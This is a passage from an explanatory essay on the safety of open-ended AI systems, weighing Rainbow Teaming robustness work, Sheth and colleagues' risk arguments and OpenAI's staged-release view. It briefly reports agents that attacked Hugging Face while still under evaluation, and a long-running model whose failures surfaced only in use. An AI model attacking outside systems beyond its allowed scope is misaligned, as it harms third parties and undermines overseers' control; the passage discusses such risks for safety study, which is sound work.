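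Others see open-endedness as a source of safety because searching for diverse challenges, as Rainbow Teaming does, can make a model more robust. Sheth and colleagues agree that this is valuable but reply that the same processes can produce failures outside what developers have evaluated. Evidence that a method strengthens a fixed model also does not establish that a model that changes itself is safe.

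A more sceptical objection is that open-ended systems may be impossible to constrain without destroying what makes them useful, and that too much caution would delay valuable discoveries. Sheth and colleagues answer that finding risks early can prevent both serious failures and the excessive regulation that might follow them.

The failures of OpenAI's long-running model appeared only in use, which complicates the demand for safety before deployment. OpenAI takes these failures as support for releasing models in stages and learning from each one. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in an evaluation, so starting safety work at deployment can also be too late. A gradual release with strict limits could address both concerns if people can understand each stage before the next begins. However, people may not be able to study an open-ended system's artifacts as fast as the system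 produces them, even if those artifacts are learnable.
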